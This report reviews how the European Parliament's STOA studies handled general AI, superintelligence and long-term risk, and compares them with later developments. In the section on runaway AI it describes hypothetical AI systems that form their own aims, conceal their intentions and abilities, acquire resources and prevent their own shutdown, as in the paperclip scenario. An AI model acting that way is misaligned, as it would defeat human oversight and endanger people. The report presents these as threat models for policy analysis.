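# General AI and long-term risk in the European Parliament's STOA studies, 2019–2022

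## What STOA is, and what it had asked about AI by 2018

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology is a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who commission assessments of new technologies for their colleagues. It is known as STOA, from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. Parliament launched it as a pilot project in March 1987 and made it permanent in September 1988, according to STOA's *History and mission*. Its subjects include hydrogen, crop protection, genome editing and artificial intelligence (AI).

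In March 2018 STOA published four experts' answers to the question of whether people should fear AI. They disagreed about, among other things, whether a machine could ever threaten humanity as a whole. In the years that followed, the Panel made AI one of its priority themes (February 2020), the European Commission proposed the AI Act (April 2021), and STOA published about thirty papers on AI and related subjects. STOA's explainers of 2019 and 2020 discuss superintelligence, although some evidence suggests that present-day harms and the drafting of regulation drew attention away from the long-term question. Judging how far this happened takes some knowledge of what these documents are and who wrote them.

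### The Panel and its authors

By early 2021 the Panel had 27 members: the Parliament's Vice-President responsible for STOA and 26 others appointed by eleven parliamentary committees for renewable terms of two and a half years. It had 24 members from eight committees after an enlargement in 2015 (Kuljanic and McCormack, 2016), and 25 members in October 2019 (Kuljanic and Millar, 2019). The members elect a chair (Eva Kaili, a Greek social democrat, from 2017 to 2021) and two vice-chairs. Any MEP may attend the meetings, but only Panel members vote. STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) lists six members from the committee on industry, research and energy, and only one each from legal affairs and from civil liberties.

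Committees and individual MEPs propose topics for STOA studies, and the Panel can accept, change, merge or reject each proposal. According to STOA's *Projects* page, the Panel considers a proposal's relevance to Parliament's work, its scientific interest, its fit with the Panel's priorities, and the evidence available on the subject. A study of general AI therefore needed a committee or MEP to propose it, and the relevance criterion presumably favoured topics related to a bill.

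STOA's remit did not exclude the far future, though. CORDIS's *Happy birthday STOA*, an article from the EU's research information service, quotes rules of 2004 under which STOA's work addresses "long to medium-term issues". STOA runs two types of project. In scientific foresight, researchers look 20 to 50 years ahead and try to cover the widest possible range of trends and impacts, including unlikely ones. Technology assessment covers technologies that people already understand fairly well. General AI looks like an obvious candidate for foresight, but all of STOA's AI studies published in 2021 were technology assessments. Only four of the 21 studies it published that year were foresight studies. One dealt with crop protection, one with genome editing and two with foresight methods.

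The MEPs leave the writing of studies to the Scientific Foresight Unit, a small team of officials inside the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS). The unit mostly hires outsiders to do the work, such as universities, research institutes, consultancies and sometimes a single researcher. For 2018 to 2022 it had a framework contract with 18 contractors in five policy areas. STOA had a modest budget of up to €650,000 in 2021 and committed €428,120 of it, which paid for 17 projects as well as workshops and peer review.

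*The ethics of artificial intelligence*, a survey from March 2020, is a typical piece of contracted work. Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues at the University of the West of England drafted it at the Panel's request, and the unit managed the project. Philip Boucher, an official in the unit, wrote the general explainers of AI himself. A contracted study may omit superintelligence only because its commission was narrow, so the in-house explainers are better evidence of what the unit thought members ought to know.

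Length matters as well, since nobody can expect a two-page note to cover everything. The documents come in these forms:

- A study is the longest form. Its authors set out their method and findings and assess a number of policy options, that is, measures for members to consider.
- An options brief condenses the policy options of one study into four pages.
- An in-depth analysis runs to 36 pages at most, according to Dunn (2016), in *European Parliament Research Service (EPRS)*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Selected recent publications* (2018) puts it together with studies, as a detailed treatment of a subject.
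- A briefing gives a general overview in up to 12 pages.
- A "What if" note takes two pages and always has a question for a title. Its author describes one trend, explores what might come of it, and ends with a part on "anticipatory law-making", meaning the laws that the trend might one day require.

STOA's publications carry a disclaimer. In the 2021 annual report, it states that the content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)" and that the opinions in it should not be taken as an official position of the Parliament. The Parliament attaches a similar notice to everything on its Think Tank website. A policy option on superintelligence in a STOA study therefore shows that an author thought it worth putting before members, not that any member agreed with it. Parliament takes positions by voting on resolutions and laws, and STOA's papers are background reading for the members who vote.

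### The four answers of 2018

The 2018 collection began with a request from one member, María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal who wanted an event on whether one could be optimistic about AI. STOA held the workshop in Brussels on 19 October 2017, and Boucher and Lawrie (2017) reported on it in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, opened with a lecture on human progress, and four speakers then took up the question. Peter J. Bentley, a computer scientist, argued that AI is good at specific tasks and will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, thought that AI could do people a great deal of good if they overcome the technical, ethical and political difficulties of developing it. Olle Häggström, a statistician, held that the chance of very bad outcomes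 may be small and is poorly understood, but that such outcomes would be grave enough that we must take them seriously. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wanted to discuss risk management instead of optimism or pessimism. He called for international cooperation and a global code of ethics, so that controversial research, such as work on artificial consciousness, would not move to countries with looser ethical standards.

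All four turned their talks into essays. *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018) explains that STOA let them choose their own arguments and style. The official record of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) describes the result as four opinion pieces. The collection is an in-depth analysis in form, but it was not designed to assess the risk, and the unit did not try to settle who was right.

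In her foreword to *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, the Spanish edition of the essays by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), Giménez Barbat warned legislators against legislating for problems that do not exist. She gave the idea that a superintelligence will inevitably turn on humanity as an example of exaggerated fear. Boucher, who ran the project, was more even-handed in his introduction. He rejected both unbridled optimism and paralysing fear, and he expected many more debates and publications in the years to come.

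Bentley's essay divides AI into the real and the fictional, a distinction that recurs in STOA's later explainers and underlies most of the subject's vocabulary. By real AI he meant specialised software, such as speech recognition, fraud detection in banks and the systems police use to read number plates. This is usually called narrow AI, meaning a system that performs well only at specific tasks. He called superintelligent general AI fiction, but that phrase combines two ideas that are better kept separate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that shows intelligence across a wide range of contexts and problems, though it need not be cleverer than a person. Superintelligence is AI with higher general intelligence than typical humans have. Someone can consistently believe that engineers will build AGI and doubt that a superintelligence would follow, or that it would be dangerous if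 it did.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Brundage's remark that people can in principle give a powerful AI almost any goal best shows why this might be hard or very important. He counted that freedom as a source of both risk and opportunity. In STOA documents, authors also use the word loosely for conformity with social values. A search for "alignment" would also return the 2021 study *Meeting the Green Deal objectives by alignment of technology and behaviour*.

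Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large scale, such as by making a biological weapon or bringing down a power grid. The AI may be perfectly aligned with its user, but the user wants to do harm. Catastrophic misuse differs from ordinary misuse in scale, so a forged video that ruins one person's reputation does serious harm but is not catastrophic.

### The documents of 2019 to 2022

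STOA kept a running list of publications on AI for its Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which it launched in December 2019. Two editions give an overview of the period: STOA's *AI Repository* (2021), dated January, and STOA's *AI Repository* (2022), dated February. Both include papers from other EPRS services, but each entry is labelled by service and document type. The earlier edition has 21 STOA publications from 2019 and 2020. The later one has 29 from 2019 to 2021: 16 studies, ten "What if" notes and three briefings. Both editions also list STOA publications from before 2019: the 2018 collection and three other papers, all on the ethics of technology, judging by their titles.

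Of the 29 publications, 19 have "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. To see what kind of AI interested STOA, we can sort these titles into three groups. A title belongs under "present use" if it contains a task, a sector or a practical problem to which people apply existing, narrow AI. It belongs under "future kind of AI" if it contains "general AI", "superintelligence" or an equivalent term. The rest belong under "neither".

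| Title contains | Number | Subjects or titles |
|---|---|---|
| A present use | 9 | Biometrics; disinformation; traffic; thermal imaging; medical imaging; passenger locator forms; becoming "greener"; dementia; coronavirus |
| A future kind of AI | 0 | None |
| Neither | 10 | *How artificial intelligence works*; *Why artificial intelligence matters*; *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*; *The ethics of artificial intelligence*; *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy*; the study of AI and EU data protection law; Boucher's explainer of 2020; "What if" notes on work, blockchain and metaphors |

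The nine-to-nil result looks lopsided, and the same rule gives eight to nil for the 2021 edition. But several things weaken it. Seven of the nine are two-page "What if" notes, which count as much as full studies. Four of those seven are about the coronavirus and date from 2020, when institutions across Europe were writing about it. "Greener" is hardly a task, and a stricter reader would drop it. "Present use" is also a loose label for titles phrased as hypothetical questions, because the use they describe may not exist yet, even though that kind of AI does.

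The lists also have gaps. Neither edition includes a December 2020 study on workplace surveillance that has AI in its title, though the catalogue of a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices has the accompanying brief, STOA's *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work (Options Brief)* (2020). Adding that study would make the count ten to nil out of twenty. Most of 2022 is also missing, because the later edition dates from February of that year.

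More seriously, the rule cannot detect what it is meant to detect. The title of the 2018 collection, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, names no future kind of AI, so the rule would count it under "neither", even though Bentley spent most of his essay on superintelligence. The same thing happens twice in the table. Boucher (2019), *Why artificial intelligence matters*, begins by contrasting tools for cancer diagnosis with self-replicating robots that might have extreme implications for humanity centuries from now, and calls the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". The project still made room for such possibilities, since STOA's project record for the briefing describes a second part on longer-term opportunities and challenges that depend on developments "that may never happen". Boucher (2020), *Artificial intelligence*, a study whose subtitle asks how AI works, why it matters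 and how people can respond, sets out to cover "the full range of current and speculative techniques" and includes pages on superintelligence, which its title and subtitle don't mention. The count therefore shows how STOA presented its work to busy members, but readers have to open the documents to learn what they cover.

Three questions are useful for assessing each study. Does it mention long-term risk from AI? Does it explain, step by step, how the harm would come about, so that a reader could judge whether it is plausible? Does it link the risk to a policy option that a legislator might act on? Each question is harder to satisfy than the one before, and a study can satisfy one but not the next.

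Bentley's essay is a good test case because he was the most sceptical of the four. He mentioned the risk and described its supposed course, in which a simple program begins to improve itself, its intelligence grows beyond anyone's control, and people end up fighting for survival. He argued that this will not happen. In his view, intelligence grows only under pressure from new and varied problems, each new kind of problem calls for a new structure that someone has to invent, and every gain requires testing that may increase exponentially. He proposed safety tests and certification for driverless cars, new driving tests for their owners, and rules to stop targeted news services from polarising the public, but he proposed no policy on runaway machines because he thought there was nothing there to regulate.

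A document that fails even the first question is harder to interpret. As Boucher's explainers show, an abstract or a table of contents cannot establish that a document never mentions the subject, since a remark about superintelligence may appear in a chapter on something else. Only a full-text search can, and it has to cover STOA's preferred terms, such as "speculative AI", as well as those common elsewhere.

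## How the in-house explainers described general AI

Philip Boucher wrote two explainers for members on how AI works. *How artificial intelligence works* (Boucher, 2019) is a ten-page briefing that covers the main techniques. Fifteen months later he expanded it into chapter 2 of his long 2020 study. AGI and superintelligence take up about two pages of the briefing and a little over four of the chapter's sixteen. The chapter kept the briefing's heading for this material, "Future waves: Towards artificial superintelligence?", but added the word "speculative".

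Either text would therefore have introduced a member to the idea of general AI, several ways it might come about, and some reasons for thinking it was a long way off, some of which have held up better than others.

### The three waves

Boucher sorts AI into three waves, roughly in historical order. The first is symbolic AI, the main approach from the 1950s to the 1990s. An expert writes rules of the form "if this, then that", and the computer follows them one by one. This works well for calculating someone's tax, because the rules are strict and the quantities are clear. It works badly for medicine, because even millions of rules could not capture what a doctor knows or keep up with changes in that knowledge. A variant called fuzzy logic allows a patient to have a fever to some degree, instead of simply having one or not.

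The second wave is machine learning, in which a computer finds its own rules from data. Boucher explains it through artificial neural networks. To recognise a cat, the network passes a photograph's pixels as signals through layers of simple units and produces an output that people read as "cat" or "no cat". At first the answers are useless. A training program compares each one with the correct label, adjusts the units slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Boucher likens the process to a hiker coming down a mountain in fog, who always takes the steepest way down he can see and may end up in a ditch instead of the valley.

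He puts two other training methods in the same wave. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. In evolutionary training, engineers might make a hundred networks play chess against one another, delete the worst players and breed new ones from the rest. In his view, none of these methods was particularly new, and the boom of the 2010s came mainly from a huge increase in available data.

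The first two waves, symbolic AI and machine learning, both produce narrow AI. The third covers AI that does not exist yet, which includes AGI and superintelligence but also more modest projects, such as a neural network that could explain its decisions as clearly as a rule-based system can. Because the third wave is defined by what has not been built rather than by a method, placing AGI in it tells a member very little about how near AGI is. Boucher addresses that question by describing the routes to AGI and arguing that existing methods will not lead to it.

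### The suggested routes and their obstacles

One suggestion is to repeat evolution inside a computer. Engineers would set up an enormous simulated world, fill it with several species of neural network and let the most intelligent reproduce. Boucher thinks this might go faster than it did on Earth, because a simulation could skip ageing, pull populations out of dead ends and select for intelligence alone. But no existing computer could handle an environment as complex as the one in which human intelligence arose. More fundamentally, he says, the networks would have no bodies or biological needs, so they might never face the problems that human intelligence developed to solve. He draws on Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, who argues that intelligence requires immersion in human society, which in turn requires a human body.

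The second obstacle seems weaker than the first, because it gives us reason to expect an evolved intelligence to be strange but not feeble. Boucher allows that such an intelligence might find surprising solutions to interesting problems. People would presumably find a very capable system harder to supervise if they could not relate to the way it solves problems.

Brain emulation avoids this difficulty by copying a human brain into software, neuron by neuron. If the copy worked, it might become superintelligent just by running on a faster computer or running for centuries, which would give it time to study every subject in every language. But the computer would have to simulate around 86 billion neurons and about 150 trillion connections in real time. The Human Brain Project, a billion-euro programme with EU funding, had made some progress in mapping mouse brains, but its models were incomplete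 and ran much slower than real time. Emulation would also require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has. In the briefing, Boucher also asked whether deleting such a mind would be murder and whether owning it would be slavery. He left both questions out of the 2020 chapter, but still wondered whether an emulated mind would feel pain or "existential terror".

Quantum computing is more a possible source of computing power for AI than a design for it. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in both states at once. This means *n* qubits can be in 2ⁿ states at once, or about a quadrillion states for fifty qubits. Boucher writes that a quantum computer could check a trillion possible solutions in a single operation. This overstates its power, because measuring the qubits gives only one result, and the best general method of quantum search would still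 need about a million steps.

Boucher named engineering as the obstacle. IBM's 50-qubit machine of 2017 stayed stable for 0.00009 seconds. Two years later, Google's 54-qubit machine took 200 seconds to do a calculation that might have taken an ordinary supercomputer up to 10,000 years, but it could not yet do anything of practical use. A general-purpose machine would need closer to a million qubits operating near absolute zero, and Boucher did not expect a reliable one for at least a decade.

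Boucher gives biological systems one short paragraph. "Wetware" means using living material as a component of a machine, and some people see gene editing and synthetic biology as a path to a future "bio-AI". He calls the idea a distant speculation, without naming a particular obstacle.

The chapter has only one paragraph on the less exotic route of improving neural networks until they become general. Boucher reports that some experts expect this to work, either because computing power keeps growing exponentially or because today's AI could help produce the next generation. He replies that "most experts agree" there are fundamental limits to both the growth in computing power and the current kind of AI, but he cites nobody. His examples of machine-written text in the chapter are news reports that follow a set format, predictive text on phones and suggested replies to messages. He does not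 mention large language models, which have since done the most to revive the question of whether AI can become general.

### Why Boucher expected a paradigm shift

The main argument comes at the end of the chapter, where Boucher asks whether the singularity is inevitable. By singularity he means the moment when AI can produce still more intelligent AI by itself and escapes human control. He thinks that AGI can look like the next stop on the present line because current tools seem so human. Set out in steps, with one that he leaves unstated, his reply is this:

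1. Today's AI identifies and categorises patterns on the basis of how people have categorised things before.
2. Doing this well is not the same as understanding the world, and a program that displays emotion does not thereby feel any.
3. Today's AI needs much more information than a person does in order to learn.
4. Its abilities do not generalise well from one task to another.
5. More progress of the same kind will not remove these limits.
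6. Reaching AGI therefore requires one or more substantial paradigm shifts.

Boucher gives good examples of the early steps. A program that seemed to tell wolves from dogs was actually detecting snow in the pictures. Another, trained on photographs of dumbbells, generated images of them with human arms attached, apparently because too few of the photographs showed dumbbells alone. Programs that represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it can calculate that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", without any concept of monarchy.

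The second step, however, does little to support the conclusion, because Boucher defines AGI by what it can do, and a machine might do all of it without understanding or feeling anything. The third step shows that learning takes a lot of data, which need not stop anyone who has enough. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth and fifth steps. Poor generalisation plainly counts against a claim to general intelligence, but it could come from the method itself or from networks that were still too small and trained on too little data. Boucher gives no reason for choosing the first explanation over the second. He also never explains what would count as a paradigm shift, which makes his conclusion hard to test.

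The chapter at least mentions that experts disagree, but the executive summary and the blog post announcing the study do not. In the post, *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*, Boucher (2020) wrote that AGI is "not possible with current technology" and would require paradigm-shifting advances. The first claim was surely right in June 2020, but a member who read only the short versions would have taken the second for a settled finding.

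Boucher was more open to discussing general AI in 2020 than in 2019. In 2019 he granted that the singularity was worth debating but said such debates do little to help with the "more urgent task" of responding to existing AI. In 2020 he still called present impacts urgent, but he also wanted people to examine many possible paths of development so that they could prepare for and influence them.

### The expert survey in the footnote

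Boucher thought AGI would likely remain speculative "for many years to come". In a footnote, he cited Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey, in which the median expert saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2045 and a 90% chance by 2075, with superintelligence some 30 years later. He added that some people consider the philosopher Nick Bostrom over-optimistic about how fast AI can develop. But Bostrom predicted in 2014 that a machine might beat the world champion at the board game Go within a decade, he noted, and it took only three years.

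These figures come from a survey described in full in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, the two philosophers sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. They avoided the term AGI and asked about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The figures in the last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that such a machine will exist.

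| Group | Replies | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
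| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The overall median for a 50% chance was therefore 2040. Boucher's "around 2045" presumably comes from the paper's abstract, which gives a range of 2040 to 2050. His "some 30 years later" is looser, because 30 years was closer to an outer limit than to the wait respondents expected. They gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance of arriving within 30.

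He also left out the last column, where respondents on average put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31%, including 18% for an existential catastrophe. The omission is understandable because the footnote is about timing, but legislators probably had more reason to know this figure than any other in the paper.

None of these numbers deserves much trust as a prediction. The largest group of respondents had attended conferences on AGI that Müller and Bostrom had helped to run. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether the majority who had not replied were more sceptical. They also excluded from their averages the 16.5% who answered that the chance would never reach 90%. They presented the results as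 a measure of opinion and warned readers against treating them as well-founded forecasts.

Asked which approaches might contribute most, and free to choose as many as they liked, 29% of respondents chose brain emulation and 29% chose evolutionary methods. More chose neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%), all of which were used in the language models that followed. None of the most-cited authors chose brain emulation, compared with 46% of the AGI group.

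The remark about Go is weaker evidence about general AI than it seems, since Go is a narrow task by Boucher's own definition. Still, it was a warning to members that AI can advance faster than forecast as well as slower.

### Learning from a few examples

Boucher described, as one of the more modest third-wave projects, a program that could learn to recognise an unfamiliar animal from "just two or three photos" by using stored knowledge of how animals move and how they look from other angles. He warned readers not to underestimate the barriers.

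He finished the study in June 2020. A month earlier, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) had presented GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained to predict the next piece of text, over 300 billion such pieces according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Until then, to make a language model do a particular task, developers usually had to retrain it on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead used GPT-3 without retraining. They typed in an instruction with no examples, one example or as many as would fit (typically 10 to 100), and let the model continue the text.

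GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was as good as that of any model retrained for the task and, like GPT-3, tested without access to documents. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition, which is roughly the closest equivalent in text to Boucher's example of the unfamiliar animal.

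This does not refute the description. GPT-3 handled only text, and even with examples it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Brown and colleagues could not say whether the examples taught it a new task or helped it recognise one from its training. They also conceded that it was trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

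That concession helps to separate two things in the third step of Boucher's argument, the information an AI system may need to become competent at all and the information it may need for each new task. GPT-3 still needed a great deal of training data, but it could then manage a new task with a handful of examples. People also draw on earlier learning, since anyone who learns to recognise an animal from three photographs has already spent years looking at animals. Boucher's imagined program would have relied on such background knowledge too.

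The experiment also bears on Boucher's unstated fifth step. Brown and colleagues trained smaller versions of the model, starting at 125 million parameters, and found that the larger ones generally gained more from the examples. Larger models of the same kind were therefore reducing at least one of the limits Boucher listed. But Brown and colleagues shared some of his doubts. They expected that scaling up pure text prediction would eventually stop being enough, and that developers would have to add something, perhaps goals learned from people, reinforcement learning or images. Boucher had already placed reinforcement learning and image recognition in the second wave, so it is doubtful that such additions would count as a paradigm shift.

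The example he chose for a future wave was already partly out of date when he published it, though it would be unfair to blame him for missing a paper that appeared as he was finishing. His account of existing systems was accurate, and Brown and colleagues open with much the same complaints about data and generalisation.

### Generality and forecasts in 2026

Researchers have since tried to measure generality. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence, and weight them equally. GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks on two of the abilities, but both models score zero on another. Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory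 storage an especially serious gap.

The score measures only part of what worried Boucher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it records how many areas of ability a system covers, not how well the system performs under unfamiliar conditions. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. For newer systems, the closest thing to a test of generalisation is ARC-AGI-3, in which a program has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan its moves without written instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The gap suggests that much of the shortfall on the standard set-up came from lost memory. Either figure is hard to reconcile with Boucher's version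 of the claim that AI generalises poorly. Some caution is in order, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is improving faster than the tests, whose reliability is increasingly in question.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society observes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint within hours of Huang's post, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

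Much depends on how AGI is defined. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some people define it by its performance and others by its internal workings or economic impact. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains a scale from Google DeepMind researchers on which "competent" AGI must beat the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers' 2025 update credited AI only with the level below, "emerging" AGI, but that was before Astra.

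Forecasts have nonetheless moved closer. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI might be as little as five years away, according to Todd. In late November his co-founder Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Müller and Bostrom's survey respondents had given a 50% chance by 2040. The comparison is rough, because Hassabis and Legg have a commercial interest and may not mean by AGI what the survey meant by high-level machine intelligence. Still, it makes Boucher's "many years to come" look less safe than it did in 2020.

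Legg revised his estimate during a run of scientific results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The original version ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. Inc. Russia adds that mathematicians have yet to work through it and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not recognised it. Several physics results from the same weeks are much less secure. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*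 (2026) stresses that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the output.

Two days after the proof appeared, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports the exchange. LeCun's objection repeats the third step of Boucher's argument, and it still has some force in the physical world, where data is harder to get than text. It also has the same weakness, because the 20 hours leave out the 17 years the learner has already spent watching things move.

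Whether current methods suffice for AGI therefore remains in dispute, and Boucher's phrase "paradigm shift" is so vague that it is hard to tell which side the evidence favours. Neural networks have come much further than he expected, without help from quantum computers or emulated brains. Yet the proof of November 2026 depended on pairing a neural network with a program that checks logic by strict rules. Boucher had listed such combinations of second-wave and first-wave AI among possible future developments.

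## Runaway AI in the explainers, and the policy options attached to it

Boucher doubted that anyone would build AGI soon, but he still wanted members to know what might go wrong if someone did. He covered this in his March 2019 briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters*, and again in chapters 3 and 4 of his June 2020 study. Both publications describe runaway AI, which is AI that takes control of its own development and escapes human control. The 2020 study also lists more than a hundred measures that legislators, developers and others might take, and ties four of them to AI that does not exist yet.

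The study is about 60 pages long and covers runaway AI in one paragraph of about 200 words, between a passage on the chance that interest in AI will collapse and another on job losses.

### Two ways to lose control

In the first scenario, Boucher imagines an AI that forms aims beyond those its makers gave it and hides its intentions and abilities until it is ready to act. He reasons that people are intelligent enough to form and pursue their own objectives, so a true AGI should be able to do the same. This shows at most that an AGI could adopt new aims. He does not address whether it would, or whether the new aims would harm anyone.

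In the second scenario, the AI keeps the aim that people gave it but pursues it to a harmful extreme. Someone carelessly tells a very capable machine to create paperclips, and it enslaves humanity in paperclip factories or turns all the matter on Earth into stationery. Boucher cites a chapter in the 2018 collection for this example. The chapter is by Olle Häggström, who argued that grave outcomes deserve attention even if they are unlikely.

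Boucher gives the instruction and the disaster but leaves out the steps between them. They are easy enough to supply:

1. The instruction has no upper limit, so by the machine's standard more paperclips are always better.
2. Steel, energy and factories all help to make more paperclips, so the machine has a reason to acquire them.
3. It would make fewer paperclips if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
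4. People would object if they knew the plan, so it has a reason to conceal it.

None of these steps requires malice or consciousness. They also show that concealment, which Boucher mentions only in the first scenario, could occur in the second.

A common objection to the paperclip case is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand that nobody wanted it to. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what people want without pursuing it, just as a fraudster knows that his victims want to keep their money. How good this reply is depends on how developers build the machine. If they train it to read instructions as a sensible person would, the paperclip case becomes less likely, although they would still need a way to check that the training had worked. Boucher's paragraph doesn't mention this dispute, so a member who read nothing else might well not take the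 example seriously.

He also describes a slower loss of control, in which no machine rebels. If people knew that an AGI made better decisions than they did, they might come to leave every decision to it. In 2019 Boucher connected this with people's existing reliance on automation, citing the 2009 crash of flight AF447, which killed 228 people. He says the crash happened partly because the pilots relied heavily on the automated flight controls and could not take over smoothly when these malfunctioned. He adds that people who hand over a task get less practice at it and tend to trust the machine over their own judgement. This argument has an advantage over the other two because the process it describes can begin with ordinary software, without a breakthrough.

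### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The two texts are closely related. Boucher reused many phrases, but a few of his changes affect the meaning.

| Subject | Briefing, March 2019 | Study, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI with its own aims | Has an advanced mind and a form of consciousness, and may foresee that people will switch it off | Has its own values and aims; consciousness and switching off do not come up here |
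| The AI with a careless aim | Capable and autonomous | Capable, autonomous and determined |
| Scale of the threat | Existential | Existential |
| Distance from existing AI | "An immense gap" | "Today's AI presents no such risks" |
| What a very small chance calls for | Some reflection | Some reflection and preparation |
| Measures | No list | More than 100, four of them tied to speculative AI |

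Removing consciousness from the first scenario was an improvement, because a machine could deceive people without being conscious. A member who thinks machine consciousness is impossible might have concluded from the 2019 version that there was nothing to worry about. The loss of the off switch is a pity, because the wish to avoid being switched off is the story's best explanation of why an AI would hide anything.

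"An immense gap" and "no such risks" were probably meant to be about equally reassuring. But readers can ask how fast a gap is closing, a question the 2020 sentence doesn't raise because "no such risks" is a flat denial about the present.

In both texts, Boucher calls AI that enslaves humanity an unrealistic scare story, and AI that frees everyone from work while looking after their health an unrealistic marketing story. He observes that people in the technical and commercial sectors often complain about the first kind while producing the second. In 2020 he added that nobody seems to imagine runaway AI turning out well, perhaps because most people cannot imagine such an outcome. This is wrong, or at least overstated, because his own reference list includes a book by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor well known for expecting self-improving AI to transform human life for the better.

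The addition of "and preparation" needs a stronger argument than a call for reflection alone, which takes members only a few hearings and some reading. Preparation may cost a good deal of money or restrict research that would have done people good.

### What follows from a very small chance

Boucher argues that the possible harm is so serious that even a very small chance of it calls for a response. In 2019 he correctly described this as a basic principle of risk assessment. People insure their houses against fire even though they don't expect one. The usual way to make the idea exact is to calculate the expected harm, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size.

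In this example, which uses invented numbers, a runaway AI would kill 8 billion people, and a €10 million safety programme would remove either 1% or 0.001% of the risk.

| Invented chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented if the programme removes 1% of the risk | Expected deaths prevented if it removes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 80,000 | 80 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 80 | 0.08 |
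| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.08 | 0.00008 |

Suppose also that a government will spend up to €3 million to prevent one death. The programme is then worth its cost if it prevents at least 3.3 expected deaths. If it removes 1% of the risk, the chance of disaster has to be at least one in 24 million, and if it removes 0.001%, at least one in 24,000.

The programme is an excellent bargain under some of the table's assumptions and a waste of money under others, even though most people would call all three chances very small. To judge whether it is worth funding, a member would need to estimate how likely the disaster is and how much a given measure would reduce that likelihood. Boucher supplies neither estimate, even though he opens the chapter by asking for arguments that are specific about the "domains, timeframes and probabilities" they concern.

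A member therefore could not use the study to judge whether runaway AI deserves more or less money than pandemics or climate change, or to rank the four measures Boucher ties to speculative AI. The study also does not establish that the chance is very small, because Boucher's wording, "even if there is only a very small chance", leaves open that it might be larger. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average chance of existential catastrophe of 18%. That figure is no more reliable than the rest of their survey, but anyone who believed it would not need an argument about very small chances.

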